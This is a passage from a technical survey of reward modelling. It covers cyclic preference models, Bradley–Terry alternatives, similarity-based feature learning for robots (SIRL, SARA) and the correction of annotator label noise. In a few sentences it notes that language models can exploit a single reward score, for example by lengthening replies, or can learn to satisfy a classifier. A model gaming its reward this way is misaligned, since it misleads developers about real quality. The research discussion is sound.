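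Using the scores to train a language model gave less clear benefits. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares replies with those of the older model GPT-4 Turbo, training with the smaller General Preference Model led to a win rate of 48.3% after three rounds, against 44.2% with Bradley–Terry. But it also led to longer replies, which the judge tends to favour. Corrected for length, the win rates were 37.7% and 42.2% respectively.

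### Later work on cyclic preferences

The idea goes back to economics, where Peter Fishburn studied skew-symmetric utility in the early 1980s. Statisticians have also applied it to sport. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, estimate the whole skew-symmetric table of log-odds between players, with a penalty that keeps its structure simple. In the video game StarCraft II, where the choice of combat units can produce rock-paper-scissors patterns, their method predicted 76.6% of match results, compared with 71.3% for Bradley–Terry. In professional tennis it did slightly worse than Bradley–Terry, with 65.2% against 65.8%. The extra flexibility evidently helps only when a single ranking leaves enough of the pattern in the comparisons unexplained.

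*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in the General Preference Model. With a two-number embedding for each reply, the model can't represent three replies that form a cycle and a fourth that beats them all. The fourth reply would need the other three to lie within the half-circle anticlockwise from it, but replies in a cycle are spread too widely around the circle to fit in one half. Longer embeddings can represent some of these combinations, but the paper proves that for any fixed length, there is a cycle for which the model can't represent a reply that beats every member.

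Their solution is to add the two kinds of score:

$$s_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + v_i^\top W v_j,$$

where *v* is an embedding of length 1 and *W* is skew-symmetric. If the fourth reply has a score of 2 and the others have 0, and the cyclic term stays between −1 and 1, the fourth reply beats each of the others with probability at least 0.73. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, Huang and colleagues report consistent but small gains over both earlier models, such as 1.23% with a network of 2 billion parameters.

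In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had more success than Zhang and colleagues at training a language model on the scores. Their method samples eight replies to a prompt and compares them separately on each pair of numbers in the embedding. It then rescales the results so that no pair dominates and adds them up. On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0, the trained model won 56.5% of the time, compared with 41.9% for a model given the same kind of training with a Bradley–Terry reward.

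With only one pair of numbers, the win rate was 44.2%. One pair is enough to represent a three-way cycle, so most of the improvement probably came from scoring several qualities separately. Umer and colleagues similarly argue that a language model can exploit a single score by improving whichever quality affects it most, such as length, while neglecting the others. They tested one starting model and one preference dataset in these comparisons, again with an AI judge.

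*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) gives some reason for caution about the scores themselves. It reports that five simplified General Preference Models, trained on the same kind of data, each agreed with the reference preferences on only 74–75% of new comparisons. Averaging their predictions raised agreement to just 75.7%.

Cycles can also appear in data when nobody has cyclic preferences. Suppose three people rank the replies A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose this kind of explanation for the inconsistent choices of language models, and fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry models instead of a skew-symmetric score. If they are right, a single model of the cycle fits the average preferences but doesn't recover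 the consistent rankings that produced them.

### Whether a reward model needs the probabilities

Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry model does more than necessary. To choose the best of several replies, a reward model only has to give higher scores to replies with higher true values, a requirement they call order consistency. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same choice as scores of 1, 10 and 1,000, although the two sets imply very different probabilities.

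Bradley–Terry training and ordinary classification can both learn to order replies correctly. Sun and colleagues label each winning reply 1 and each losing reply 0, train a classifier on individual replies, and use its logit as the score. This works with any standard classifier, and in more than 12,000 training runs they found it a workable alternative to Bradley–Terry. But it discards information about the other reply in each comparison. A mediocre reply that beat a terrible one gets the same label as an excellent reply that beat a good one, whereas Bradley–Terry takes the other reply's score into account.

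They also prove that a model which agrees with the annotators' choices will mostly agree with the true order, but the guarantee is weak at realistic error rates. For example, if the model agrees with 99.5% of the choices and the annotators are right at least 97.3% of the time on every pair, the theorem guarantees only that the model orders at least 70% of pairs correctly.

Order consistency doesn't require the two replies to answer the same prompt, and Sun and colleagues recommend comparisons across prompts. Replies to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so annotators should make fewer mistakes. In one example from their model, doubling the spread of quality raises the share of correct choices from 67.5% to 77.8%. Such comparisons would also link the prompts and remove each prompt's free constant. But the model assumes that an annotator's accuracy depends only on the difference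 in quality, and people may find it hard to say whether a tax explanation is better than a limerick. Seeking larger differences also conflicts with the earlier advice to compare replies of similar quality, which applies when the goal is to estimate the scores accurately rather than just rank the replies.

Ranking replies correctly isn't always enough for reinforcement learning, which maximises the average reward. Suppose one language model always writes replies worth 4, and another writes replies worth 0 or 9 with equal probability. The second has the higher average, 4.5. A reward model that outputs the square root of the true value ranks every reply correctly, but it gives the first language model an average of 2 and the second only 1.5.

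The spread of the scores also affects how fast training goes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a common form of reinforcement learning progresses slowly when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the replies the language model currently writes. A less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores can therefore lead to faster improvement than a more accurate one.

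### Similarity answers can't rank the groups

Suppose four replies answer an arithmetic question. Replies 1 and 2 are correct, and replies 3 and 4 are wrong. An annotator judges all six pairs, answering "yes" for (1, 2) and (3, 4) and "no" for the other four. The table shows two sets of membership vectors that fit these answers perfectly.

| Reply | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
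| 1 (correct) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 (correct) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 3 (wrong) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 4 (wrong) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

If a developer used membership in group 1 as a reward, the first solution would reward the correct replies and the second would reward the wrong ones. Both have a loss of zero, and repeating the same questions or asking them about more replies would never help to choose between them. The two solutions differ by the sign change from the two-group formula, which leaves every similarity probability the same but reverses every preference.

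If the annotator grouped the replies by correctness, a single reliable preference comparison between replies 1 and 3 would show which group is better, and so rank both correct replies above both wrong ones. If the annotator grouped them by tone or length instead, the comparison would still rank reply 1 above reply 3 but would not reliably show where the other two rank.

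## Using similarity judgements to help train a reward model

Similarity answers can show which aspects of an item people care about, but not which group is better. A developer can use them to learn a few features, which are numbers describing those aspects, and then use preference comparisons only to learn how much people value each feature. Robotics researchers have tested this two-stage method on robot movements.

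### The two-stage recipe

Suppose a household robot carries mugs to a table. First, people judge which of the robot's trajectories (the paths its arm takes) are alike, and a network learns to give similar trajectories similar embeddings. Then one person says which trajectories they prefer, and a small reward model learns from those comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model takes the embedding as input instead of the raw positions of every joint.

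The second stage may need few comparisons. If the reward is a weighted sum of four features, for example, only the four weights are left to learn. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) still models a robot user's preferences as a weighted sum of this kind. A network that starts from raw positions has to learn both the features and the weights from the same answers, and it may pick up accidental patterns instead. If most of the preferred paths happened to start on the left, it might learn to reward starting on the left.

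People with different preferences can also share features. Someone carrying a favourite mug may want the robot to stay close to the table in case it slips, while someone with a steaming dish may want it to stay high, but height matters to both. If collecting 1,000 similarity answers in the first stage saves each person 50 preference comparisons, the number of comparisons saved matches the number of similarity answers after 20 people.

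The recipe fails if the similarity answers ignore a feature that matters for value. If the annotators judge only the path and not how far the mug tilts, the network can give an upright trajectory and a tilted one the same embedding. The reward model then has to score them equally, so no number of preference comparisons can train it to penalise tilting, which spills the coffee. The first requirement in *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) is that the features capture everything the person's true objective depends on. Letting the preference comparisons retrain the embedding could restore a missing feature, but would probably take more comparisons.

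### SIRL

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), *SIRL* (similarity-based implicit representation learning; Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced similarity questions to reward learning. Annotators see three trajectories and pick the odd one out. Bobu and colleagues chose this format over yes/no questions to avoid the threshold problem.

They train the embedding with a triplet loss. Let *a* and *b* be the two trajectories the annotator picked as most alike, *n* the one left out, and *d* the squared distance between two embeddings. The loss for one answer is

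$$\max\big(d_{ab}-d_{an}+\alpha,\,0\big)+\max\big(d_{ab}-d_{bn}+\alpha,\,0\big).$$

The loss is zero when *n* is farther from both *a* and *b* than they are from each other, by at least the margin α. For example, suppose each embedding is a single number, with *a* at 0, *b* at 1 and *n* at 2, and the margin is 1. The first term is zero because 1 − 4 + 1 is negative. The second is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, because *b* is as close to *n* as to *a*. Training would move *b* towards *a* and away from *n*.

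Bobu and colleagues then freeze the embedding and train a second network on top of it with the Bradley–Terry loss.

#### Tests with simulated people

They first tested the method in two simulated environments, each with four true features. GridRobot crosses a 5-by-5 grid containing two obstacles and a laptop, and its features are the distances to these three objects and the robot's final angle. JacoRobot is a seven-joint arm whose features are its height above the table, how upright its hand is, and its horizontal distances from a laptop and a person. The network compressed each trajectory to six numbers, from 19 for GridRobot and 2,037 for JacoRobot.

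The simulated annotators picked the two trajectories with the closest feature values and always preferred the trajectory with the higher reward, which was a weighted sum of the same four features. They therefore made no mistakes and never ignored a feature that mattered, so the simulations couldn't test the recipe's main weakness.

Bobu and colleagues compared SIRL with four other ways of getting an embedding:

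- VAE used a variational autoencoder, trained without any human answers.
- MultiPref learned from the preference comparisons of 10 or 50 simulated people with different rewards.
- SinglePref learned from the comparisons of one simulated person who weighted all the features equally.
- Random kept the network's random starting weights.

MultiPref and SinglePref received as many preference comparisons as SIRL received similarity answers. One test measured how well a linear formula could recover the true features from each embedding. Another trained reward models for 20 new simulated people, with 10 to 190 preference comparisons each, and checked the models' predictions on further comparisons.

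With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL beat every alternative on both tests in both environments. With 100 answers on the arm, SIRL's reward models did no better than those built on Random or VAE, depending on whether it had started from a pretrained autoencoder. Random often beat the embeddings trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that those embeddings learned features that fitted the training data but didn't generalise to new rewards.

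None of the alternatives used the extra 1,000 answers for preference comparisons from the person whose reward was being learned. The results therefore support the recipe when the features will be reused for many people, but don't show that it saves effort for one person.

#### Tests with real people

For the user study, Bobu and colleagues recruited ten people aged 20 to 28, most with technical backgrounds. They reduced the arm's environment to two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Each participant answered 100 similarity questions, then 100 preference comparisons based on an assigned scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that the robot should avoid by staying high. The researchers trained one shared embedding on all 1,000 similarity answers. They trained a separate reward model for each person on 70 of that person's preference comparisons and tested it on the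 other 30.

SIRL's embedding predicted the true features about twice as well as a random one (p < 0.0001). It also led to better predictions of preferences, as the table shows. The F statistic compares the difference between the two methods with the variation within each. The last column, calculated from F, is the share of the variation in accuracy that the choice of embedding explains.

| Test of preference accuracy | F(1, 18) | p | Variation explained |
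|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' own comparisons | 6.02 | 0.025 | 25% |
| Same, with the person's similarity answers left out | 4.75 | 0.043 | 21% |
| Simulated comparisons | 16.11 | < 0.001 | 47% |

The second row matters for cost, because it suggests that a new user can benefit from other people's similarity answers without giving any.

Bobu and colleagues caution that the effect was much smaller with people than in simulation. They attribute this partly to the interface, since two movements could look alike from one viewpoint and different from another. Some participants also struggled when one pair matched in height and another matched in distance from the laptop. Their answers may have depended on which feature they valued more, but the method assumes that similarity judgements don't depend on preferences.

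The researchers also described both features to the participants beforehand, which they say almost "engineered" how people thought about the task. The study shows that similarity answers can teach a network two features the researchers already knew about. Finding features that nobody has named would be a harder test.

### Features from browsing and from images

Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, object that similarity questions are tedious and separate from what users want to do, which is to customise their robot. They used the same kind of triplet loss but took the triplets from people's browsing. Twenty-five people designed signals for a small robot called Kuri by looking through videos, sounds and head movements, up to about 100 at a time. The options a person tried on the robot formed one set, and the options they ignored formed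 another. Each triplet had two items from one set and one from the other.

Trying an option took 9 seconds on average, while answering a question about which of three options was best took 27 seconds. Another 42 people then ranked behaviours. Features from browsing, combined with an autoencoder, predicted their choices best for videos and sounds, but for head movements a random network did equally well. The method treats two sounds that nobody tried as alike, even if they have nothing else in common. Dennler and colleagues didn't compare it directly with SIRL.

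Learning from camera images is another difficulty. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) notes that earlier methods, including SIRL, relied on hand-defined features or on simple inputs such as positions. *What Matters to You?* (2023) found that learning a reward directly from images required too many preference answers to be practical. Both papers therefore use preference feedback to train the visual features, which then reflect what people prefer rather than general similarity.

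### Replacing SIRL's first stage with the pairwise similarity loss

SIRL uses neither yes/no questions nor the inner-product loss. If it did, the first stage would produce a membership vector for each item instead of a free embedding. The simplest reward model on top would be a weighted sum,

$$r_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,m_{ik},$$

where the preference comparisons determine the weights *w*. An item that belongs wholly to group *k* has the reward *w*ₖ, and so does every other item in that group. The model learns one reward per group and can't rank items within a group.

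Suppose two replies to an arithmetic question are both correct, but only one explains its steps. If annotators group replies by correctness, both replies have the same membership vector and so the same reward. More comparisons or a more flexible network wouldn't help, because the network's inputs would still be identical. With ten equal groups, a tenth of random pairs fall within one group, where the model does no better than chance, so a perfect ranking of the groups would predict at most 95% of preferences. With two equal groups, the limit is 75%.

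In return, the second stage would need few comparisons. Ten groups have about 3.6 million possible orders, and each reliable comparison can at best halve the number remaining, so 22 comparisons could be enough to rank them all. Annotators make mistakes, so a project would need more.

Mixed memberships allow some rewards between those of the groups. An item split evenly between two groups gets the average of their rewards, which is reasonable if the split reflects uncertainty about which group is right. But training pushes the membership vectors towards certainty, so most items end up close to one group's reward. SIRL's embeddings can represent gradual differences more easily. For example, a path 20 cm above the table can be embedded between paths at 10 cm and 30 cm, and the reward can rise steadily with height.

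The rotation ambiguity can make the groups impossible to recover, but it does no harm to a reward that is a weighted sum of memberships. Suppose the reward is 3 times an item's membership in group 1. Items with memberships of 0.5 and 0.2 then have rewards of 1.5 and 0.6, a difference of 0.9. The half-turn from earlier changes these memberships to 0.167 and 0.467. With a weight of −3, the rewards become −0.5 and −1.4, and the difference is still 0.9. The second stage can therefore learn the same preferences from the rotated vectors, even though the groups are wrong.

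To rank items within a group, the reward model needs information beyond the membership vector, such as features from a pretrained network. Alternatively, the first stage could keep the yes/no questions but learn free embeddings with a logistic function.

### SARA

In *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (SARA), Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) ask people only for preferences, not for similarity judgements. The similarity in the title is a number that the network computes.

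SARA sorts the trajectories from the preference comparisons into a preferred set and a non-preferred set, discarding the record of which trajectory beat which. One encoder network turns each trajectory into a vector. On every pass through the data, the method randomly splits each set into two subsets, and a second encoder summarises each subset as a single vector. Training pulls the two preferred summaries together, does the same for the two non-preferred summaries, and pushes the preferred summaries away from the non-preferred ones.

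After training, the encoders summarise all the preferred trajectories as one fixed vector. The reward at each moment is the cosine similarity between that vector and the vector for the robot's trajectory so far. It equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Rajaram and colleagues argue that a few wrong labels should have little effect on a summary of the whole set, because the mislabelled trajectories have little in common with the rest.

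To test this, they took data sets of 100 to 500 preference comparisons and flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random, leaving out ties. They then trained simulated robots on the resulting rewards. The comparison methods were Preference Transformer, which uses a Bradley–Terry loss; a version of Preference Transformer that drops the comparisons with the highest loss during training; and DPPO, which trains the robot's behaviour without a reward model. The table averages their reported scores over six walking, hopping and kitchen tasks, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

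| Labels flipped | SARA | Preference Transformer | Same, dropping high-loss comparisons | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.8 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 |
| 10% | 78.0 | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 |
| 20% | 77.7 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 |
| 40% | 70.7 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 |

SARA and Preference Transformer perform almost equally with up to 10% of labels flipped, and SARA does better at 20%. Across the 24 combinations of task and error rate, SARA beat Preference Transformer 16 times and lost 8 times (p = 0.0065). That p-value is probably too optimistic, because the test assumes that results at four error rates on the same task are independent. Results also varied widely between training runs. On one hopping task with 40% of labels flipped, SARA averaged 65.8 with a standard deviation of 28.9.

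Rajaram and colleagues also tried a version that contrasts individual trajectories instead of sets and then fits a Bradley–Terry reward. On the same hopping task with 10% of labels flipped, it scored 65.2, compared with 83.7 for SARA. Because this version changes both the encoder and the reward, we can't tell which change matters. Splitting each set into 16 small subsets instead of two is a cleaner test. With no flipped labels, it lowered the score from 84.7 to 76.8, which suggests that summarising large sets helps.

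They don't present SARA as a general replacement for Bradley–Terry, which can do better when the labels are accurate. On another hopping task with no flipped labels, Preference Transformer scored 89.6 and SARA 80.5.

### Language models

As of late 2026, no published reward model for a language model appears to use the two-stage recipe with human similarity answers. Researchers have mostly used such answers for evaluation. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compares language models' judgements about words with people's, and *Aligned Machine* (2026) makes a similar comparison for embeddings of text and images.

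*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives some indirect support for the recipe. People rated the morality of 50 actions described in text and judged how similar the actions were. A simple learning program then tried 25 of the actions, received rewards based on the morality ratings, and used a language model's similarity scores to generalise from one action to another. The more closely those scores matched people's judgements of similarity, the fewer immoral actions the program chose, including among the 25 actions it hadn't tried.

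The human similarity answers were used only to measure how well models agreed with people, not for training, and models that agree with people may also be better in other ways. In a control experiment, Wynn and colleagues rewarded the program for the number of characters in each description, and human-like similarity was no longer the best guide. People don't judge actions by the length of their descriptions, so their similarity answers don't reflect the only feature that determines this reward.

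The closest work on training language models uses yes/no similarity answers in the reward itself. The answers come from *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), which labelled 1,100 pairs of replies. Its written criterion was that two replies differ if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same. A classifier trained on 1,000 of the pairs agreed with the human label on 79% of the other 100. It predicts the answer for each pair directly, without membership vectors.

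*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) retrained this classifier to handle longer texts. The method samples eight replies to a prompt and scores each one's quality with an ordinary reward model. To reduce the reward for repetition, it then multiplies each score by the share of the other replies that the classifier labels as different. For example, if two of four jokes are the same, each of those two differs from two of the other three and keeps two-thirds of its score.

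Compared with training on quality alone, this raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 55.2%. The number of distinct replies in ten attempts rose from 2.1 to 5.5, slightly above the model's 5.3 before training. *NoveltyBench* counts distinct replies with a classifier trained on the same human labels, so some of that gain may come from learning to satisfy the classifier. The win rate comes from a separate AI judge, so it doesn't have this problem.

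## Labelling errors, their cost and their correction

Annotators can mislabel a pair even when it has a clear right answer. They may click the wrong button, or mistake a husky for a wolf and match it with the wrong animals. These errors follow different patterns, and the pattern can matter as much as the overall error rate.

### Flips and confusion

A label flip records an answer as its opposite, whatever the items are. If the flip rate is *q* and the true probability of a "yes" is *p*, the data contain a "yes" with probability

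$$q + (1-2q)\,p.$$

Confusion occurs before the annotator answers, when they mistake an item of one group for an item of another. They then answer consistently with that mistake. A confusion matrix *A* has one column for each true group, and the entries in a column are the probabilities that the annotator places an item of that group in each of the K groups.

Suppose there are ten equal groups, and the annotator puts each photograph in the wrong group 20% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine groups. Each column of *A* then contains one 0.8 and nine entries of about 0.022. Two photographs from the same group get a "yes" if the annotator places both correctly (0.640) or makes the same mistake about both (0.004), for a total probability of 0.644. Two photographs from different groups get a "yes" with probability 0.040. The table compares the effect of these mistakes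 on 10,000 random pairs with the effect of flips at the same overall error rate.

| | Confusion, 20% of items | Flips, 7.1% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs labelled "yes" | 644 | 929 |
| Matching pairs labelled "no" | 356 | 71 |
| Non-matching pairs labelled "yes" | 356 | 640 |
| Non-matching pairs labelled "no" | 8,644 | 8,360 |
| Share of all labels that are wrong | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Share of "yes" labels that are wrong | 36% | 41% |

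At an error rate of 7.1%, more than a third of the "yes" labels are wrong in both cases, because so few random pairs match. Confusion also mislabels more than a third of the true matches, while flips mislabel only 7%. Flips raise the number of "yes" labels from 1,000 to 1,569, which someone on the project might notice. When confusion is even, the number stays at 1,000, so a normal share of "yes" labels is no evidence that the labels are good.

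### What the plain loss learns from confused answers

With unlimited data, a network trained with the plain pairwise similarity loss matches the probabilities in the data. Under confusion, the probability of a "yes" for items *i* and *j* is the inner product of *Am*ᵢ and *Am*ⱼ, where *A* is the confusion matrix and *m* is an item's true membership vector. The network therefore learns the confused memberships *Am*, which describe where annotators tend to place each item.

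In the example, an item that belongs wholly to group 1 gets a vector with 0.8 on group 1 and 0.022 on each of the others. Evenly spread confusion moves every membership vector 22% of the way towards the uniform vector, so the largest entry stays in the same position. If you only need each item's most likely group, the confused memberships give the right answer.

However, none of these vectors has a zero entry, so they all lie strictly inside the simplex (the triangle, or its counterpart for more groups). They therefore can't be sufficiently scattered, and the rotation ambiguity returns. With three groups and the same 20% error rate, items that belong wholly to one group have the vector (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) or a rearrangement of it. These vectors can all rotate together by up to 15.6° in either direction and stay inside the triangle, without changing any inner product. At the limit in one direction,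 (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) becomes (0.783, 0.217, 0).

At this error rate, a rotation can't give items that belong wholly to different groups their largest entries in the same place. In the example with ten groups, the inner product of such an item's vector with itself is 0.644. The vector's entries sum to 1, so the largest must be at least 0.644. If items from two groups had their largest entries in the same place, their inner product would be at least 0.644 × 0.644 = 0.415, but it must be 0.040 to fit the data.

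Mixed items are more easily assigned to the wrong group. With three groups, an item whose true membership is (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) has the confused membership (0.45, 0.415, 0.135), in which group 1 still has the largest share. After the 15.6° rotation, the membership becomes (0.402, 0.461, 0.137), and group 2 has the largest share.

Uneven confusion can do more harm. If annotators mistake 60% of huskies for wolves, a husky's membership after confusion is largest for the wolf class, and collecting more answers of the same kind won't change that.

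### Memorised errors

A second problem is that real projects have limited data. With 10,000 random pairs from 10,000 photographs in ten groups, there is only about one "yes" for every ten photographs, and in the example 36% of the "yes" labels are wrong. There are rarely other "yes" labels about the same photographs to outweigh a wrong one. A flexible network can fit the wrong label by changing its output for those two photographs, and its output for similar photographs may change too.

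The plain loss encourages the network to memorise wrong answers, because a wrong "yes" for a pair with a predicted probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the loss. A developer who knows or can learn the confusion matrix can correct for this by including the error rates in the predicted probability. If 4% of non-matching pairs get a "yes", the predicted probability of a "yes" stays at or above 0.04, even when the network places two photographs firmly in different groups. A wrong "yes" then adds at most −log 0.04 = 3.2 to the loss. Its gradient also fades as the network becomes more confident that the photographs don't match, so there is little pressure to memorise the answer.

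### Estimating the confusion matrix first

Wu, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Class Classification from Noisy-Similarity-Labeled Data*, estimate the matrix from the noisy similarity labels alone, in two stages:

1. They train a network with the plain loss, so that it learns the confused memberships. For each group, they find the item with the highest predicted membership and treat it as an anchor item. The anchor's confused membership is then one column of *A*.
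2. They fix the estimated matrix as an extra layer after the softmax and train a network again. The loss compares the noisy labels with the inner products of the confused memberships. Afterwards they remove the extra layer and use the softmax output as the corrected membership.

The rotation problem affects the first stage, since a rotated solution would give the wrong columns. In the example with three groups, such a solution would imply that annotators mistake group 1 only for group 2. In practice the estimates were close. On three image data sets with 60% of class labels corrupted, the total error in the matrix was 7% to 11% of the sum of its entries.

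For these tests, Wu and colleagues replaced a share of the class labels with other classes chosen at random, then labelled a pair of photographs "yes" if their corrupted classes matched. The table gives the test accuracy, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the accuracy when they supplied the true matrix instead of estimating it.

| Data set | Class labels corrupted | Plain loss | Estimated matrix | True matrix |
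|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 75.6% | 78.8% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 63.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 44.6% | 51.0% | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 48.4% | 48.8% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 32.8% | 40.3% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 21.9% | 31.4% | 36.5% |

The correction helped in every row, but it recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Even with the correction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 28 points between the lowest and highest rates of labelling error.

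Labelling errors did very little harm on handwritten digits. With 60% of class labels corrupted, 80% of the "yes" labels were wrong, yet the plain loss still reached 96.9% accuracy and the correction raised it only to 97.3%. The plain loss should still rank the correct group first when errors are evenly spread and pairs are plentiful, as they were here (a batch of 128 images contains 8,128 pairs). Accuracy fell much more on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of errors, which suggests that memorisation is a bigger problem when images are harder to classify.

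Wu and colleagues also used two data sets whose class labels contained real errors. On a million photographs of clothing in 14 classes, the correction raised accuracy from 66.2% to 67.5%. On photographs of 101 kinds of food, it raised accuracy from 48.1% to 71.2%. They attribute the larger gain to matches being rare among 101 classes. That can't be the whole explanation, because matches are just as rare in CIFAR-100, where the gain never exceeded 10 points. For both the clothing and food photographs, they computed the similarity labels from class labels, so no annotator had judged a pair.

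### Learning the confusion and the groups together

Nguyen and colleagues' method, VolMaxDCC, learns the confusion during training and doesn't need to find anchor items. Nguyen and colleagues write the probability of a "yes" as

$$(Am_i)^\top (Am_j) = m_i^\top B\, m_j, \qquad B = A^\top A,$$

and train the entries of *B*, which lie between 0 and 1, along with the network. They never need *A* itself. In the example with ten groups, the correct *B* has 0.644 on the diagonal and 0.040 everywhere else. A matrix with 1 − *q* on the diagonal and *q* elsewhere would represent label flips, so the same formula can also absorb those.

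A free *B* creates a new ambiguity. The network can output the confused memberships with *B* equal to the identity matrix, or the true memberships with the correct *B*, and the two solutions fit the data equally well. To choose between them, Nguyen and colleagues add a volume term to the loss:

$$-\lambda \log\det\big(MM^\top\big).$$

Here *M* is the matrix with one membership vector per column, and λ sets the strength of the volume term. The determinant grows as the vectors spread apart. If every item in the example belongs wholly to one group, the determinant for the true memberships is about 92 times that for the confused ones, so the term favours the true memberships.

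They prove that this recovers the true memberships, up to renumbering the groups, under the following conditions:

- Confusion depends only on an item's true group, and one matrix describes all the answers.
- *A* has full rank. For instance, annotators can't treat two groups in exactly the same way, because then no answer would tell those groups apart.
- The true memberships are sufficiently scattered, and the network can represent them exactly.
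- The pairs are random and the number of answers grows without limit.
- Training finds the lowest possible loss and, among all solutions that reach it, the one with the largest volume.

The theorem sets no upper limit on how often annotators are wrong. With ten groups and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong groups, *A* loses full rank only when the annotator is wrong 90% of the time, which is the same as guessing at random.

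The last condition is hard to meet because, in practice, training minimises the sum of the two terms, so the volume term competes with the fit to the answers. When every item belongs wholly to one group, the determinant is the product of the group sizes, which is largest when the groups are equal. A large λ could therefore push unequal groups towards equal sizes. The three data sets that Nguyen and colleagues used have equal or nearly equal classes, so their experiments couldn't reveal this problem.

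#### Tests with machine annotators

To produce realistic errors, Nguyen and colleagues trained classifiers on small numbers of labelled photographs and labelled a pair "yes" if a classifier put both photographs in the same class. Classifiers trained on fewer photographs produced more labelling errors. Each test used 10,000 photographs, 10,000 random pairs and features from a pretrained network. The table gives the accuracy on the training photographs, averaged over five runs. K-means used the same features but no pair labels.

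| Data set | Wrong answers | K-means | Plain loss | VolMaxDCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 0% | 71% | 93% | 91% |
| | 8.3% | | 78% | 80% |
| | 10.3% | | 72% | 79% |
| | 15.0% | | 56% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 78% | 92% | 91% |
| | 4.9% | | 86% | 86% |
| | 8.7% | | 76% | 83% |
| | 10.9% | | 68% | 82% |
| ImageNet-10 | 0% | 85% | 97% | 97% |
| | 3.4% | | 92% | 94% |
| | 6.9% | | 84% | 92% |
| | 11.2% | | 65% | 91% |

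As the error rate rose, the plain loss eventually did worse on all three data sets than k-means, which doesn't use the yes/no answers. This had happened by an error rate of 8.7% on CIFAR-10 and 6.9% on ImageNet-10. VolMaxDCC stayed above k-means throughout. At low error rates it performed about the same as the plain loss, with no gain on CIFAR-10 when 4.9% of answers were wrong.

These error rates are more severe than they look. If a classifier's mistakes were evenly spread, a 10.9% error rate on pairs would mean that it had misclassified about a third of the photographs and that about 55% of the "yes" labels were wrong.

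A classifier's mistakes also depend on what each photograph looks like, which breaks the theorem's first condition. The improvement despite this is encouraging. However, because the mistakes depend on appearance, the network can learn them as a pattern. At the highest error rate, the network trained with the plain loss scored 69% on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 68% on training photographs, so the damage wasn't confined to the photographs in the mislabelled pairs.

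VolMaxDCC's results in other tests were more mixed. A deeper network raised its accuracy on STL-10 from 79% to 85% when 15% of answers were wrong. On ImageNet-10, with less thoroughly trained features, it lost its lead at moderate error rates. With 4.4% of answers wrong, C-IDEC, the method by Zhang, Zhan and colleagues that adds a reconstruction loss and a clustering loss, scored 94% and VolMaxDCC scored 92%. With 5.8% wrong, both scored 92%.

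Nguyen and colleagues describe confusion matrices as new to similarity annotation, although Wu and colleagues had used one three years earlier. They left the earlier method out of their comparison, so it isn't clear whether the volume term does better than estimating the matrix first.

#### Tests with crowd workers

Only the Mechanical Turk answers in these experiments came from people. With 23.09% of these answers wrong, VolMaxDCC reached 95% accuracy on the training photographs and 94% on new ones. C-IDEC came second with 91% and 90%, and k-means scored 84% on the training photographs.

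The error rate alone can't explain these results. C-IDEC scored 91% when 23.09% of the crowd's answers were wrong, but only 80% when 11.2% of the machine's answers were wrong. If the crowd pairs were random, only about a tenth of them would match, and answering "no" every time would give an error rate of 10%. To reach 23.09%, workers would have had to say "yes" to so many non-matching pairs that at least 70% of all the "yes" labels were wrong. It would be surprising for C-IDEC to reach 91% with labels like that.

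One possible explanation is that the pairs weren't random. If half of them matched and workers were equally accurate on matching and non-matching pairs, only 23% of the "yes" labels would be wrong. If workers mostly erred by missing matches, even fewer would be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues say they drew 10,000 pairs at random in all their experiments, but the crowd test used 8,994, and neither the description of the test nor the appendix explains how they chose those pairs. They released the annotated pairs, so other researchers can count the matches.

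The comparison also leaves out the plain loss, so although VolMaxDCC beat the other methods on these answers, we can't tell how much of its 95% comes from correcting errors.

### Weighting answers by their reliability

When errors are flips and the flip rate is known, a simpler option is to trust every answer less. Manduchi, Chin-Cheong and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Conditional Gaussian Mixture Model for Constrained Clustering*, treat each answer as a soft preference about how to group the items, with a weight proportional to

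$$\log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

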